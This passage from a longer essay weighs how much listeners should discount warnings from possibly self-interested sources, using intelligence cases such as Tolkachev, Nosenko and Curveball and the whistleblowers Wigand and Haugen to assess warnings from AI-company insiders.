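Barnes's results are the best sign in these experiments that people discount too much. If a scientist made up the data behind a claim, the scientist's word is worth almost nothing, and readers should return to what they would have thought without it. The conflict of interest did 84 percent as much damage as this kind of fabrication among the students and 124 percent as much among the adults. Readers therefore reacted to a consulting contract roughly as they would to proof that the report was worthless. By the likelihood ratio, that reaction makes sense only for someone nearly certain that the consultant was insincere.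 The evidence isn't conclusive, because the scientist had fabricated only "some of the data", so the report may have kept some value. Participants may also have marked a claim down out of disapproval, despite their instructions.

A clearer sign that listeners discount too much would be that they end up thinking a claim less likely than they did before anyone made it. A suspected motive can't justify that unless the source is a plant. Khemlani and Oppenheimer describe some experiments in which belief in the original cause fell only to its starting point and others in which it fell lower. Barnes and colleagues did not measure what participants believed before they heard from the scientist. On its own, one of the claims had an average rating of 3.03, on a scale where lower ratings were more favourable and the midpoint was 3.5. A conflict of interest would have pushed the rating to about 3.6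 among students, slightly on the unfavourable side. The students could have discounted the claim too much, or they could simply have doubted it anyway if no scientist had vouched for it.

The failure of the attacks on competence is just as puzzling, because in the formula a careless source can be worse than a dishonest one. Participants may not care about competence, or the attacks may have failed because a university's poor reputation and colleagues' opinions are weaker evidence than an official finding of fraud or eight years of payments. Competence did matter in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979), in which people valued hypothetical used cars using estimates from friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral sources. Sources who knew more about cars had more effect on the valuations. Bias in a price is also easy to correct, since a buyer can take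 something off an estimate from the seller's friend instead of ignoring it. Similarly, a listener who thinks an insider leans towards alarm might read a forecast of "10 percent" as 5 percent, which would still be a serious risk.

Khemlani and Oppenheimer also describe work from 1995 in which Michael Morris and Richard Larrick set out what a person would need to know to discount correctly: how common each possible cause is, how reliably it produces the effect, whether the causes tend to occur together and how many there are. To discount an AI insider's warning correctly, a listener would need to know how many employees hold grudges, how often a grudge leads to a public warning and whether real danger makes grudges more likely. None of these experiments provides such figures for AI companies. Their participants also had only a few sentences to go on, whereas an auditor or regulator who suspects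 a whistleblower's motives can ask for documents.

A listener's estimate of the danger could depend heavily on whether resentment and real danger tend to occur together. Suppose that 40 percent of insiders become resentful at a company that ignores a real danger, because managers brush their concerns aside, but only 20 percent do at a safe company. Learning that an insider is resentful then doubles the odds that the danger is real. If the resentment also leaves the listener only half sure that she is sincere, her warning multiplies the odds by another 1.63. Together they raise the listener's estimate from 10 percent to about 27 percent, compared with 22.9 percent after a warning from someone the listener trusted completely. These numbers are invented, and the result would reverse if most grudges came from pay disputes and missed promotions. A listener who learns of a grudge therefore needs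 to find out what it was about and whether it began before or after the insider raised the concern.

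## Why intelligence services suspect defectors who volunteer

An insider's resentment or ideology can make a warning worthless as evidence, but the warning is evidence that the danger isn't real only if the source was planted. Intelligence officers have to consider whether they are dealing with a plant whenever a stranger offers them secrets. Some of the suspicion of AI insiders takes the same form, and the clearest example is the claim that somebody orchestrated Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Intelligence services have had decades to learn how to test such suspicions, and they made some of their worst mistakes by taking them too far.

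### Walk-ins and dangles

A walk-in is a person who offers secrets to an intelligence service that did not recruit them. Begoum's *Observations on the Double Agent*, a CIA journal article from the early 1960s, includes people who make the offer by telephone, by letter or through an intermediary.

A dangle is a false volunteer whom one intelligence service sends to another to deceive it or learn from it. He may tell his new contacts many true things, but he hides that his own service sent him. A volunteer's bona fides are the evidence that he is who he claims to be and that no adversary controls him.

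A dangle can be useful to the service that sends him even if he never tells an important lie. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden 2003) says that the KGB, the Soviet security service, used dangles in Moscow to identify CIA officers, so that the government could expel them, and to learn how the CIA worked. A dangle who wins the other side's trust can also report on its training, equipment and staff. Begoum adds that a dangle can waste a rival's time, put false information in its files or make it look foolish in public. The most ambitious use is to deceive a rival about a government's intentions, which works best after the dangle has earned trust with accurate reports.

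Genuine volunteers at first look much like dangles, the false volunteers sent by a rival service, and both Royden and Begoum count genuine volunteers among the CIA's best sources. A service that turned away every walk-in would be safe from dangles but would lose some of its most valuable agents.

### Checking a volunteer's bona fides

In January 1977 Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet military research institute, approached the CIA's Moscow chief at a petrol station used by diplomats, asked whether he was American and left a note on the chief's car seat. The CIA refused his repeated approaches for more than a year, according to Royden, a retired CIA officer who worked from the agency's files. The case illustrates most of the checks that a service makes on a volunteer.

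Officers need to establish a volunteer's identity. Tolkachev left his name out of his early notes because he worried about who might handle them, and CIA headquarters would not allow a meeting with a man it couldn't identify. In February 1978 he explained that he was afraid to write much about his life, and that without those details "for security reasons you are afraid to contact me". He gave the CIA all but two digits of his telephone number, then stood at a bus stop holding two pieces of plywood with a missing digit on each. The wife of Gardner Hathaway, the CIA's new Moscow station chief, drove past and wrote them down. Two weeks later Tolkachev gave the CIA his name, address and place of work.

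They also need to know whether he has access to valuable information. His first notes gave no sign that he did. His December 1977 note included two typed pages about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft, which convinced Hathaway that the CIA should try seriously to reply.

To check a volunteer's consistency, the interviewer questions him closely and compares his answers with his earlier statements and with the files. Begoum recommends an early polygraph test, with more later, and following up any leads quickly, since "it is not possible to un-recruit a man". The most dangerous things for a volunteer to hide are earlier ties to an intelligence service and a second, secret way of communicating with it. The interviewer also compares the volunteer's stated reasons with those his story and behaviour suggest. But Begoum doesn't treat a discreditable motive as grounds for rejection. He writes that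 vindictive people often make the best double agents, because they enjoy deceiving their comrades day after day.

Some tests of whether a volunteer is genuine are weaker than they look. CIA handwriting experts studied one of Tolkachev's notes and concluded that he was intelligent, self-disciplined and careful about details. They were right about him, but they might have concluded the same about a conscientious KGB officer.

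Later, in March 1979, a senior military official wrote that everything in Tolkachev's material that could be checked against American photographs and intercepted communications agreed with them. This is better evidence than a steady manner, though a competent adversary would give its dangle true material to hand over. Such checks are most useful when they involve facts the adversary doesn't realise the other side already has.

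The remaining question is whether the adversary would ever give such secrets away. Officials at headquarters apparently would not risk a meeting without information that would do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union. They found the December sample very interesting but not damaging enough. In September 1978, Tolkachev sent letters in secret writing about new radar and weapons-aiming systems, which finally persuaded senior managers that he was genuine. Military officials later said his information had saved them up to five years of research and development.

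A walk-in who reveals a sensitive secret is more likely to be genuine, but the secret doesn't prove it. Begoum warns that the Soviets would sacrifice valuable information to make an important double agent believable. He concludes that even a walk-in who reveals something so sensitive that his service would surely never give it up may still be a provocation.

### Genuine volunteers who struggled to be heard

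Tolkachev first approached the CIA fourteen months before an officer spoke to him on the telephone, and almost two years before their first meeting. Once he banged on the CIA chief's car, and the chief ignored him. The officials who refused him had sensible reasons. The new secretary of state was about to visit Moscow, other operations were at a delicate stage, and the agency had recently brought two officers home after their cases were compromised. But Tolkachev wrote in March 1978 that he would give up if this attempt failed.

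Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, had similar trouble in 1960. Over several months he gave letters to two American students and to a British and a Canadian businessman. He finally reached American and British intelligence through another British businessman, Greville Wynne. Royden writes that Penkovsky's information about Soviet missiles became critical to the United States during the Cuban missile crisis.

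Vasili Mitrokhin, who spent years copying secret KGB documents before defecting in 1992, went to the Americans first. Walker (2025) recounts in *KGB defector turned to Britain only after US rejected him several times* that his disguise was so good that staff at the American embassies in Riga and Vilnius did not take him seriously. Someone sent a cable about him to CIA headquarters, but nobody there acted on it. A young diplomat at the British embassy in Vilnius offered him a cup of tea and suggested that he return when officers from MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, could assess him. According to Walker, the Americans eventually paid to bring him out and resettle him in exchange for full access to his material. The FBI called his archive the "most important and comprehensive" source of its kind, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *KGB Spy Revelations Rock Britain*. The Independent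 credited the archive with the 18-year sentence of Robert Lipka, an employee of the American codebreaking agency who had spied for the KGB.

These three cases don't show that most walk-ins are honest. They are famous because the volunteers persisted and turned out to be valuable. Nobody can count the genuine volunteers who gave up, and few people write about the dangles whom a service rightly ignored.

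Officers can have good reason to check a volunteer even if they think he is probably a dangle, a false volunteer sent by the other side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they see an 80 percent chance of this. Meeting a dangle loses them 1 unit, because an officer is expelled, while meeting a real agent gains them 20. The meeting has an expected gain of 4 units and an expected loss of 0.8, so they should go. If meeting a dangle lost them 10 units, the expected loss would be 8, and they should stay away or, like the CIA with Tolkachev, look for a less risky way to learn more.

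Suspicion of outsiders also did little to protect the CIA from its own staff. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer, betrayed Tolkachev, whom Soviet authorities arrested in 1985 and executed the next year. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for Moscow for almost nine years. After his arrest in 1994, the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the agency's inspector general to investigate, because the court record did not explain how Ames had escaped detection for so long.

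### Yuri Nosenko and the theory of a plot

The best-known case of suspicion going too far is that of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who contacted the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected in early 1964, soon after President Kennedy's assassination. Nosenko said that he knew the KGB's file on the assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, and that the KGB had never used Oswald, which is what Moscow would have wanted Americans to believe.

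Another defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had already warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed him. When Nosenko contradicted Golitsyn, they could treat this as a sign that Nosenko was a plant. The CIA confined Nosenko for more than three years, much of the time in a specially built cell, but never got a confession. It later cleared him and employed him as a consultant.

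In a 1987 article, *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment*, Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who became known for his work on how analysts reason, compared five rival approaches to judging whether the defector Yuri Nosenko was genuine. The approaches start from different questions and can give different answers. Heuer concluded that Nosenko was genuine.

- **Motive.** Officers ask what the adversary would gain from a deception. Moscow had an obvious reason to deny any link with Oswald, but it would have had the same reason if the denial was true.
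- **Anomalies.** Officers look for contradictions and lies. Nosenko had exaggerated his rank and invented a telegram recalling him to Moscow, which he used to hurry the Americans into accepting him. Genuine defectors also lie to improve their prospects, so a lie need not be the work of the KGB.
- **Litmus test.** Officers compare the volunteer with a source they already trust. For Angleton that source was Golitsyn, so the result depended on whether Golitsyn was right.
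- **Cost accounting.** Officers add up what the adversary lost. Nosenko helped the Americans find hidden microphones in their Moscow embassy. His critics replied that Golitsyn had already given away much of what he revealed, so the KGB had little left to lose.
- **Prediction.** Officers work out what should happen later if the volunteer is a plant, and wait. Later Soviet defectors who knew of the case supported Nosenko's story, and believers in a plot had to suspect them as well.

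The last approach was the strongest test of the theory, but its supporters could still rescue it by claiming that the plot was larger. Readers do something similar when they decide that each new AI insider who agrees with a suspected one must belong to the same campaign. Insiders may agree because they share a source, but a reader who believes this should be able to name evidence that would count against it.

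CIA officers also disagreed about facts that should have been easy to settle. In March 1964 some of them claimed, as a point against Nosenko, that he had supplied almost no useful intelligence compared with other Soviet sources. An internal rebuttal said this was wrong and that these officers had consulted none of the three people with the experience to make the comparison.

It is uncertain how much intelligence the CIA lost because of the affair. The CIA's reviewers of what it called the "Monster Plot" had no time to study in depth the effect on other operations against the Soviet Union, and the people they interviewed disagreed. The dispute also affected careers, and officers who expect to suffer for believing a source are poorly placed to judge him. *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, a CIA tribute, recounts that Heuer feared his position on Nosenko would stop him from advancing in operations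 and that he considered retiring in 1975.

### Telling the truth until a lie is worth most

The fear of planted sources is reasonable, because some have fooled their targets for years. *Cassidy's Run* (2000), by the journalist David Wise, describes one case. In 1959 the FBI arranged for Joseph Cassidy, an American army sergeant, to play volleyball with a Soviet military intelligence officer, who then recruited him. Over roughly two decades Cassidy gave the Soviets thousands of pages of genuine documents that American officials had approved for the purpose. He mixed in false reports of American success with a nerve gas that scientists had failed to turn into a usable weapon. The operation also led the FBI to Soviet spies living in the United States.

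*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) explains mathematically why a double agent would tell the truth at first. In its model, one person must decide whether to trust another without knowing the other's motives. Words alone cannot establish reliability, so a person becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy therefore has a reason to imitate a friend until betraying the listener is worth more than keeping the listener's trust.

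In a simplified example with invented numbers, a planted source reports once a month for four months. A successful lie gains the handlers 1 unit in each of the first three months and 10 in the fourth. Each true report loses them 2 units because it gives away a real secret, and nobody believes the source again after discovering a lie. Lying at once gains 1 unit. Telling the truth for three months loses 6 units and the final lie gains 10, a net gain of 4, so the handlers should wait. If each true report lost them 4 units, waiting would leave them 2 units worse off, and they would do better to lie at once.

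Intelligence services ask what an adversary would be willing to give away because a patient plant would supply the same harmless truths as a genuine defector. For example, a listener might start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the source is a plant. If a plant would always tell the truth for the first three months, three accurate monthly reports leave that probability at 50 percent. If a plant would have a 20 percent chance of lying in each of those months, the same reports lower it to about 34 percent. Only truths that harm the adversary, or that a plant would have had another reason to avoid, can lower it much further.

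Trust is also risky in later models. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) models a spy who may be secretly reading a target's messages. Each time the spy does nothing, the target becomes less suspicious and communicates more honestly, which makes the information more tempting to use. Once suspicion falls below a threshold, the target becomes completely honest, and a spy who is reading the messages is certain to act on them. *Trusting a Double Agent* (Grant, 2021) models a double agent and two rival services, and finds that the more one service trusts the agent, the more inclined the agent is to side against it.

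None of these models gives the proportion of volunteers who are plants. They describe how a plant would act, so they justify continued checking more than disbelief.

### Who would be running an AI insider?

Anyone who compares an AI insider with a dangle has to say who controls the insider. Begoum defines control as the capacity to start, change or stop an agent's behaviour by physical or psychological pressure. Friends do not gain that capacity merely by editing an insider's resignation letter or introducing the insider to reporters. Evidence of control would be payment for particular claims, instructions on what to say, or threats if the insider refused.

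The employer is one party that could be behind an insider's warning, as the charge of hype suggests. The obvious test is whether the disclosure harms the company. Saying only that AI will soon be astonishingly capable does the company little harm and may help it attract investors, whereas saying that managers skipped a safety test gives regulators something to investigate and customers a reason to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo's claim about the testing of GPT-4 on Bing was of the second kind, since it was awkward for both Microsoft and OpenAI and didn't advertise the model.

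A company might still accept some embarrassment for a larger gain, as the Soviets accepted the loss of real secrets. But that explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's old exit agreements, because a company that wanted former employees to spread alarm about its conduct would have had little reason to make them promise not to criticise it.

The other candidate is an advocacy network that wants stricter regulation or a halt to AI development. The test of harm is almost useless here, because a leaked document about a skipped safety test would hurt the AI company but not the network. A better test is whether the insider has disclosed things the network would rather keep quiet, such as a model passing a demanding test or managers delaying a launch after staff objected. According to Begoum, the best guide to what an agent will do later is the agent's original affiliation and how long and intense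 it was, so an insider's years in a movement are relevant. But an insider who speaks openly about those years is not hiding the affiliation, as a dangle would have to.

The comparison with defectors also fits the advocacy network poorly for a more basic reason. Critics of AI safety groups usually accuse them of believing in the danger too readily, not of knowing that AI is safe and hiding it. If the critics are right, the network's warnings are weak evidence of danger, but they are not evidence of safety. The employer seeking publicity doesn't fit either, because it would welcome talk of danger whether or not its systems were safe.

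### Where the comparison fails

The identity of AI insiders is seldom in doubt. Tolkachev spent a year trying to tell the CIA who he was without being killed, whereas AI insiders usually sign their names, and former colleagues can say whether they worked on the systems they describe. Strangers can also examine a named insider's past, which no outsider could do with a secret agent. But going public can also bring them fame, a reward Tolkachev could not have had while he was spying.

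The legal risks also differ. A dangle's own service protects him from punishment because it sent him, while a genuine spy may be executed. An AI insider may be sued or lose shares. An employer that had staged the disclosure could quietly agree not to enforce its contracts, so a real lawsuit would be evidence against staging. A lawsuit would not be evidence against the theory that an advocacy network arranged the disclosure, because the network cannot release anyone from a promise made to an AI company.

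Sobel's double agent also needs repeated dealings with the same listener. An employee who resigns and issues one warning has had little chance to build a record of true statements and then exploit it. The model applies better to AI companies and campaign groups, which make public claims year after year and could use a reputation for accuracy to make a false claim believable.

Outsiders can check some insider claims far more openly than the CIA could check a Soviet radar design. Reporters can look for a second witness, and the company can publish its test records or confirm part of the story, as Microsoft did with Kokotajlo's. But the public has nothing like the photographs and intercepted messages that supported Tolkachev's account. If a company keeps its records private and contracts keep other employees quiet, an honest insider's claims can be as hard to verify as a walk-in's.

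Following up on an AI insider's warning is much less risky, however. CIA officials hesitated over Tolkachev because a mistake could expose their officers and methods to the KGB. A regulator who requests an AI company's test records because of a false warning mostly loses staff time. The regulator may not even need to trust the insider to decide the records are worth requesting.

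## Curveball and the failure to weigh a source's interests

The CIA locked up Yuri Nosenko, a genuine defector, because some of its officers would not believe him. Before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake when they believed Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He had an obvious reason to lie, since he was seeking asylum in Germany, and he described truck-mounted biological weapons laboratories that did not exist.

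President George W. Bush later appointed a commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, to find out why the agencies had been so wrong about Iraq's weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, published in 2005, draws on classified files and interviews with hundreds of officials, but the commissioners did not interview al-Janabi or the Germans who handled him. Five German officials gave their account in the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, and it differs from the commission's in places.

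### From a refugee centre to the United Nations

Al-Janabi flew to Munich in November 1999. He told immigration officials that he had embezzled Iraqi government money and faced prison or worse at home. They sent him to a refugee centre, where he joined a long line of Iraqis seeking visas. He then changed his story and told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had led a team fitting out trucks to brew germs, with a programme to improve seeds for farmers as the cover.

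BND officers questioned al-Janabi from January 2000 to September 2001, usually in Arabic through a translator, but sometimes in English and later partly in German. They sent German summaries to a Munich team from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military. The team translated these into English and wrote its own summaries. The DIA circulated 95 reports from him, and the CIA circulated another six. The CIA relied on the DIA's translations for most of what it knew, which worried one CIA officer, according to the National Security Archive.

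American analysts became steadily more certain that Iraq had biological weapons. In May 1999, before al-Janabi reached Germany, they thought Iraq was "probably continuing" to work on them. In December 2000 they wrote that a single source suggested Iraq had produced such weapons, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2002 they had "high confidence" that Iraq had them, according to a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, although al-Janabi had provided nothing new for a year.

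Colin Powell, the secretary of state, took the story to the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003. He described an eyewitness who had been present while the trucks produced germs and when an accident killed twelve technicians. The German officials told the Los Angeles Times that al-Janabi had only heard rumours of an accident and never claimed to have seen anyone make germs. The WMD Commission, however, attributes the claim that he was at the accident to al-Janabi himself, and officials in Washington could not question him to settle the matter.

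### Who doubted him, and why Powell did not hear

The BND refused to let the Americans question al-Janabi, saying that he spoke no English and disliked Americans. It made one exception before the war, in May 2000, when it let a doctor working for the CIA take a blood sample to see whether al-Janabi had been exposed to germs in the accident. The Germans introduced the doctor as a German. The test was inconclusive.

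That meeting produced the earliest of the doubts in the table, which combines the accounts of the WMD Commission and the Los Angeles Times.

| Date | Who had doubts | Grounds | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The doctor | Al-Janabi spoke excellent English and seemed badly hung over | The doctor told CIA officials informally |
| Early 2001 | The BND | He was "out of control" and its officers could not find him | CIA analysts learned of this, but those at other agencies did not |
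| 2001 | Two foreign services | Satellite images showed a wall where he said trucks drove | Analysts set the images aside |
| April 2002 | British intelligence | His reports were inconsistent, and he sometimes behaved like a fabricator | Britain still believed much of his account, and CIA analysts kept their confidence in it |
| Autumn 2002 | The BND's representative in Washington | He had had a breakdown and might be inventing things | Tyler Drumheller, the CIA's head of spying in Europe, says he told three CIA offices |
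| January 2003 | The CIA's station in Germany | The BND could not verify his claims | Drumheller's division passed a similar warning to an aide of the CIA's deputy director |

Some of the doubters did not know how much depended on al-Janabi. Drumheller thought the German warning was "no big deal" because he assumed that other sources supported the same conclusion. The October estimate encouraged that assumption by attributing its claims about mobile laboratories to several sources, although al-Janabi had supplied about 100 reports and the others had supplied only one each. It also called him "credible", which apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible.

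At a meeting on 19 December 2002, one of Drumheller's subordinates argued with a CIA weapons analyst about whether to rely on al-Janabi. She had written in an e-mail beforehand that he "was more forthcoming and cooperative when he needed resettlement assistance" and had possibly been embellishing. She also pointed out that his reporting had improved markedly over time and declined once Germany let him stay. She was trying to weigh his interest in resettlement. The analyst answered that al-Janabi's reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The deputy director's assistant, who had called the meeting, trusted the analyst as the expert on the case and drafted a summary that played down the doubts.

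The German service privately called al-Janabi unreliable but officially stood by him, and its representative had warned Drumheller that it would deny the private doubts if anyone asked. Inside the CIA, senior managers thought analysts should decide whether to believe him, and criticism became milder as officials wrote it down and passed it to their superiors. When the doctor repeated his concerns by e-mail on the eve of Powell's speech, his supervisor replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said.

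Senior officials disagree about what was said in the days before the speech. Drumheller says he told deputy director John McLaughlin in a meeting that al-Janabi might be a fabricator, and mentioned problems to director George Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin remembers no such meeting, and Tenet denies that he and Drumheller discussed the matter. The WMD Commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had passed any of the doubts to Powell, who spent days trying to remove weak claims from the speech.

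### The Iraqi National Congress sources

Three other sources seemed to confirm al-Janabi's story. One was an asylum seeker who retracted his account in October 2003. The CIA later concluded that another was not the direct source of the information attributed to him. The third was a former Iraqi major introduced to the DIA by the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group that wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown.

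Officials did detect the major's lie. By May 2002 the CIA and a foreign service had judged him a fabricator, and the DIA issued a warning about him. But the DIA did not withdraw his report or attach the warning to it, so analysts who read the report had to remember the warning themselves. Within months they were using his claim again. The October estimate cited it from a *Vanity Fair* article that quoted him as an unnamed defector, and Powell repeated it at the United Nations. A DIA official who knew about the warning attended two of the meetings to prepare the speech, but did not realise that the claim came from the major.

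The estimate also used a second INC source, who described a possible new nuclear site. The CIA later concluded that the INC had directed him and that he too was a fabricator, but it judged that the two men had a "negligible" effect on the agencies' overall conclusions. Investigators found no evidence that the INC had coached or controlled al-Janabi, although his brother had reportedly been a bodyguard for the group's leader, Ahmad Chalabi.

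### The withdrawal and the confession

After the invasion, CIA analysts went to Iraq to confirm al-Janabi's story and found it was false. He claimed to have begun secret work at an engineering office in 1995, but his former supervisors told them the office had dismissed him that year. Travel records showed he had been abroad when the accident supposedly happened. CIA managers still hesitated, partly because they wanted to question him themselves. The BND finally allowed this in March 2004. He could not explain the contradictions. In May the CIA declared his reporting fabricated, and every report based on it had to be recalled.

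The CIA suspected that Curveball had lied to get asylum. German officials had told him to wait his turn, and he offered information to speed up the process. But in February 2011 he gave the *Guardian* a political motive. "I had the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime," he said, as quoted by RFE/RL, adding that he and his sons were proud of it. He also told CBS News that he had helped to remove Saddam Hussein.

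His confession needs as much care as his original story, because after deceiving two governments he would rather be remembered as a liberator than as someone who lied for a visa. The timing fits the CIA's explanation better. He began talking about mobile germ laboratories after applying for asylum, and he largely stopped cooperating in 2001, once he had it. If his main aim had been to bring down Saddam, he had good reason to keep talking. He may have wanted both, and a false story could have served either aim.

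### What would have exposed the lie

The agencies paid too little attention to what al-Janabi stood to gain, could not question him, had no sound independent confirmation of his claims, and already expected to hear what he told them. Fixing some of these failures would have helped more than fixing others.

Weighing al-Janabi's interest in asylum would have made analysts less confident in him, but it would not have exposed him. DIA officials did not try to assess his honesty, because they saw themselves as a "conduit" and left the judgement to analysts. They should have known better, since Iraqi refugees in Germany were notorious for exaggerating. German officials told the journalist Bob Drogin that every Iraqi lied to get asylum, as he recalls in *Six Questions for Bob Drogin on Curveball and the Iraq War* (Harper's, 2007). But an engineer who really had built germ trucks would have wanted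 asylum too, so al-Janabi's wish for it could not show whether he was lying.

The likelihood ratio shows how much suspicion alone could have changed the analysts' estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the laboratories exist. A sincere engineer would describe them 80 percent of the time if they exist and 5 percent of the time if they don't, while an insincere applicant would describe them 50 percent of the time whether or not they exist. An analyst who is 90 percent sure that the engineer is sincere should raise the estimate to 89 percent, while one who is only 20 percent sure should raise it to 58 percent. The more suspicious analyst could not honestly write "high confidence", but would still think the laboratories more likely than not.

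The number of al-Janabi's reports should not have reassured anyone, because they all depended on his honesty. Treating them as 100 independent witnesses would have made almost any story look certain.

Direct access alone would not have been enough either, since the Germans had it for twenty months without establishing that he was lying. The CIA officer who established this in 2004 questioned him with the help of satellite images and evidence gathered in Iraq after the invasion. Without such material, an interview in 2000 might only have produced more convincing detail. But it could at least have shown whether al-Janabi claimed to have seen the accident, and if the German officials are right, Powell would then have had no eyewitness.

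Independent confirmation was more promising, but the analysts mostly had evidence that the story was plausible. American contractors had found that Curveball's design would work, and some buildings stood where he had said they were. A fraud who had once worked in the right office could have described both, especially with help from published material. When the weapons analyst said at one meeting that she had confirmed many of his details on the internet, Drumheller's subordinate retorted that Curveball had found them there too, a participant told the Los Angeles Times.

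A better test would use a fact that an honest witness would know and a fraud would probably get wrong, such as the wall at a site near Baghdad. Al-Janabi had built the Germans a model of the site, showing how trucks drove in and out of a warehouse, and claimed to have helped assemble a truck there in July 1997. Satellite images from that May showed a wall blocking the way. By 2001 the analysts knew that the images conflicted with his account.

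The BND may have had an even earlier chance. Near the end of 2000, its officers and British colleagues questioned al-Janabi's former boss, who said al-Janabi was lying, according to Watching America's *I Lied to Free My Country*, a translated press report. The boss had his own interest, since an Iraqi official might well deny a secret weapons programme. Al-Janabi's reaction was more revealing, though the account of it is his own. He told the *Guardian* that he retracted his story when confronted but that the BND still took him seriously, according to DefenceTalk's *Defector Admits Fabricating Crucial Iraq WMD Intel Report*.

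The analysts' expectations explain why the wall did not change their minds. They had some reason to think it was temporary, because the Iraqis had once broken down part of it and rebuilt it. They also speculated that Iraq had put it up to deceive American satellites, which was not a foolish suspicion, since Iraq had hidden a large biological weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. But if a clear path would have supported al-Janabi and a blocked one showed only that Iraq was being deceptive, no image could count against him. The officers who suspected Nosenko had used the same reasoning to reject him as a source.

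UN inspectors visited the site a few days after Powell's speech. They found a solid wall six feet high, and their samples contained no trace of germs. These findings were enough to show that the account was false, provided that the analysts accepted them. The invasion began about six weeks later, and the CIA did not withdraw the reports for another year. The WMD Commission blamed the error mainly on the agencies' assumptions about Iraq, and less on the managers' failure to act on doubts. The delay in withdrawing the reports after the inspection supports that view.

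### Interest as a reason to check

Al-Janabi's wish for asylum was a good reason to check whether the wall was there, but it could not settle the question. If the CIA had ignored him for that reason alone, it would have been right about him by luck. The same rule would have led it to ignore the Iraqi defectors, who presumably wanted something too, and who helped to reveal after the 1991 war that Iraq's nuclear programme was far larger than any intelligence service had supposed.

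Trusting a source because of an admirable motive is no safer. An analyst could have argued that al-Janabi hated a brutal dictator and was risking his relatives' lives, since CIA officers believed Iraq would kill the family he had left behind if it identified him. That might have made him seem brave, but a truck still could not have passed through the wall. People who dismiss an AI insider as an ideologue, or believe one because she seems selfless, can neglect to find out what happened.

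Germany rewarded al-Janabi with asylum, a furnished flat and enough money to live on without working. He also spoke in secret, so the former colleagues and childhood friends who later called him a liar had no chance to do so publicly before the war. An employee who criticises an AI company under her own name, and loses shares or a career by doing so, has much less reason than he had to invent a story.

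## Attacks on the motives of Frances Haugen and other technology whistleblowers

When an employee criticises a company under her own name, the company can investigate her. In the 1990s investigators working for the American cigarette maker Brown & Williamson compiled a dossier on Jeffrey Wigand, its former head of research. His case predates the big software scandals, and the attack on him can now be compared with what later came out about the company.

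### The dossier on Jeffrey Wigand

Brown & Williamson paid Wigand $300,000 a year until it forced him out in 1993. In sworn testimony that leaked in January 1996, Wigand said that Thomas Sandefur, the company's former chairman, had lied when he told Congress he did not believe nicotine was addictive. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says* reports that Wigand also accused company lawyers of repeatedly concealing damaging research. The company's lawyers denied that Sandefur had lied.

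Even an anti-smoking advocate who agreed to help Wigand in 1993 suspected that the tobacco industry had planted him as a spy.

The company's side went much further. Time reported that two private detectives called at the home of one of Wigand's former colleagues and asked for help with a "personality sketch". The resulting dossier was 500 pages long, according to History on Trial, a Lehigh University website. Some of it came from a file Wigand kept of his complaints to businesses, according to *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996). The complaints included a demand that one business pay a cleaning bill for water-damaged items, and the investigators used the file to suggest that he had committed fraud. John Scanlon, a publicist hired by the company's law firm, spread charges of shoplifting and spousal abuse and called Wigand a "habitual liar".

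Wall Street Journal reporters examined the charges and found "scant evidence" for them, according to a 60 Minutes transcript on McSpotlight. The Justice Department began investigating whether Scanlon and the company had intimidated a witness.

Although the dossier failed, Brenner did find Wigand prickly and quick to rage, and thought he wanted personal vindication. She added that revenge and anger often drive whistleblowers, but she saw little reason to doubt his scientific information.

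The company's own papers supported his central claim, regardless of what the dossier contained. A paralegal had leaked thousands of pages of them in 1994, including a 1963 memo in which Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that "nicotine is addictive". In 2006 a federal judge found that the major American cigarette makers, including Brown & Williamson, had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine. Nobody charged Sandefur with perjury, which would have required proof of what he personally believed.

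### What Haugen took and what she alleged

Frances Haugen worked at Google, Pinterest and Yelp before she became a product manager at Facebook, now Meta (Fortune, 2021). She photographed thousands of internal documents and gave them to Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter. In an interview for *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’* (Cadwalladr, 2026), she recalled that she was sure of some things when she first approached Horwitz, and that they were "pencilling the lines together" on the rest.

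The Journal began publishing stories based on the documents in September 2021, and in early October Haugen revealed her name on 60 Minutes and testified to the Senate. She said that Facebook's own research had found that its app Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies, that the company exempted prominent users from some of its rules, and that its ranking system rewarded divisive posts. She told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that Facebook had misled investors. *Whistleblower to Senate* (Goodkind, 2021) reports that she also called the company "morally bankrupt".

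Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, left the personal criticism of Haugen to his spokespeople. He replied in a 1,300-word statement that several claims made at the hearing "don't make any sense", according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. He did not name Haugen in the statement or in a staff meeting where he discussed her for about 20 minutes. He told staff that some of her claims about polarisation were "pretty easy to debunk". The New York Times' *After Whistle-Blower Goes Public, Facebook Tries Calming Employees* quoted those remarks from a recording of the meeting.

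### Which charges against Haugen were right

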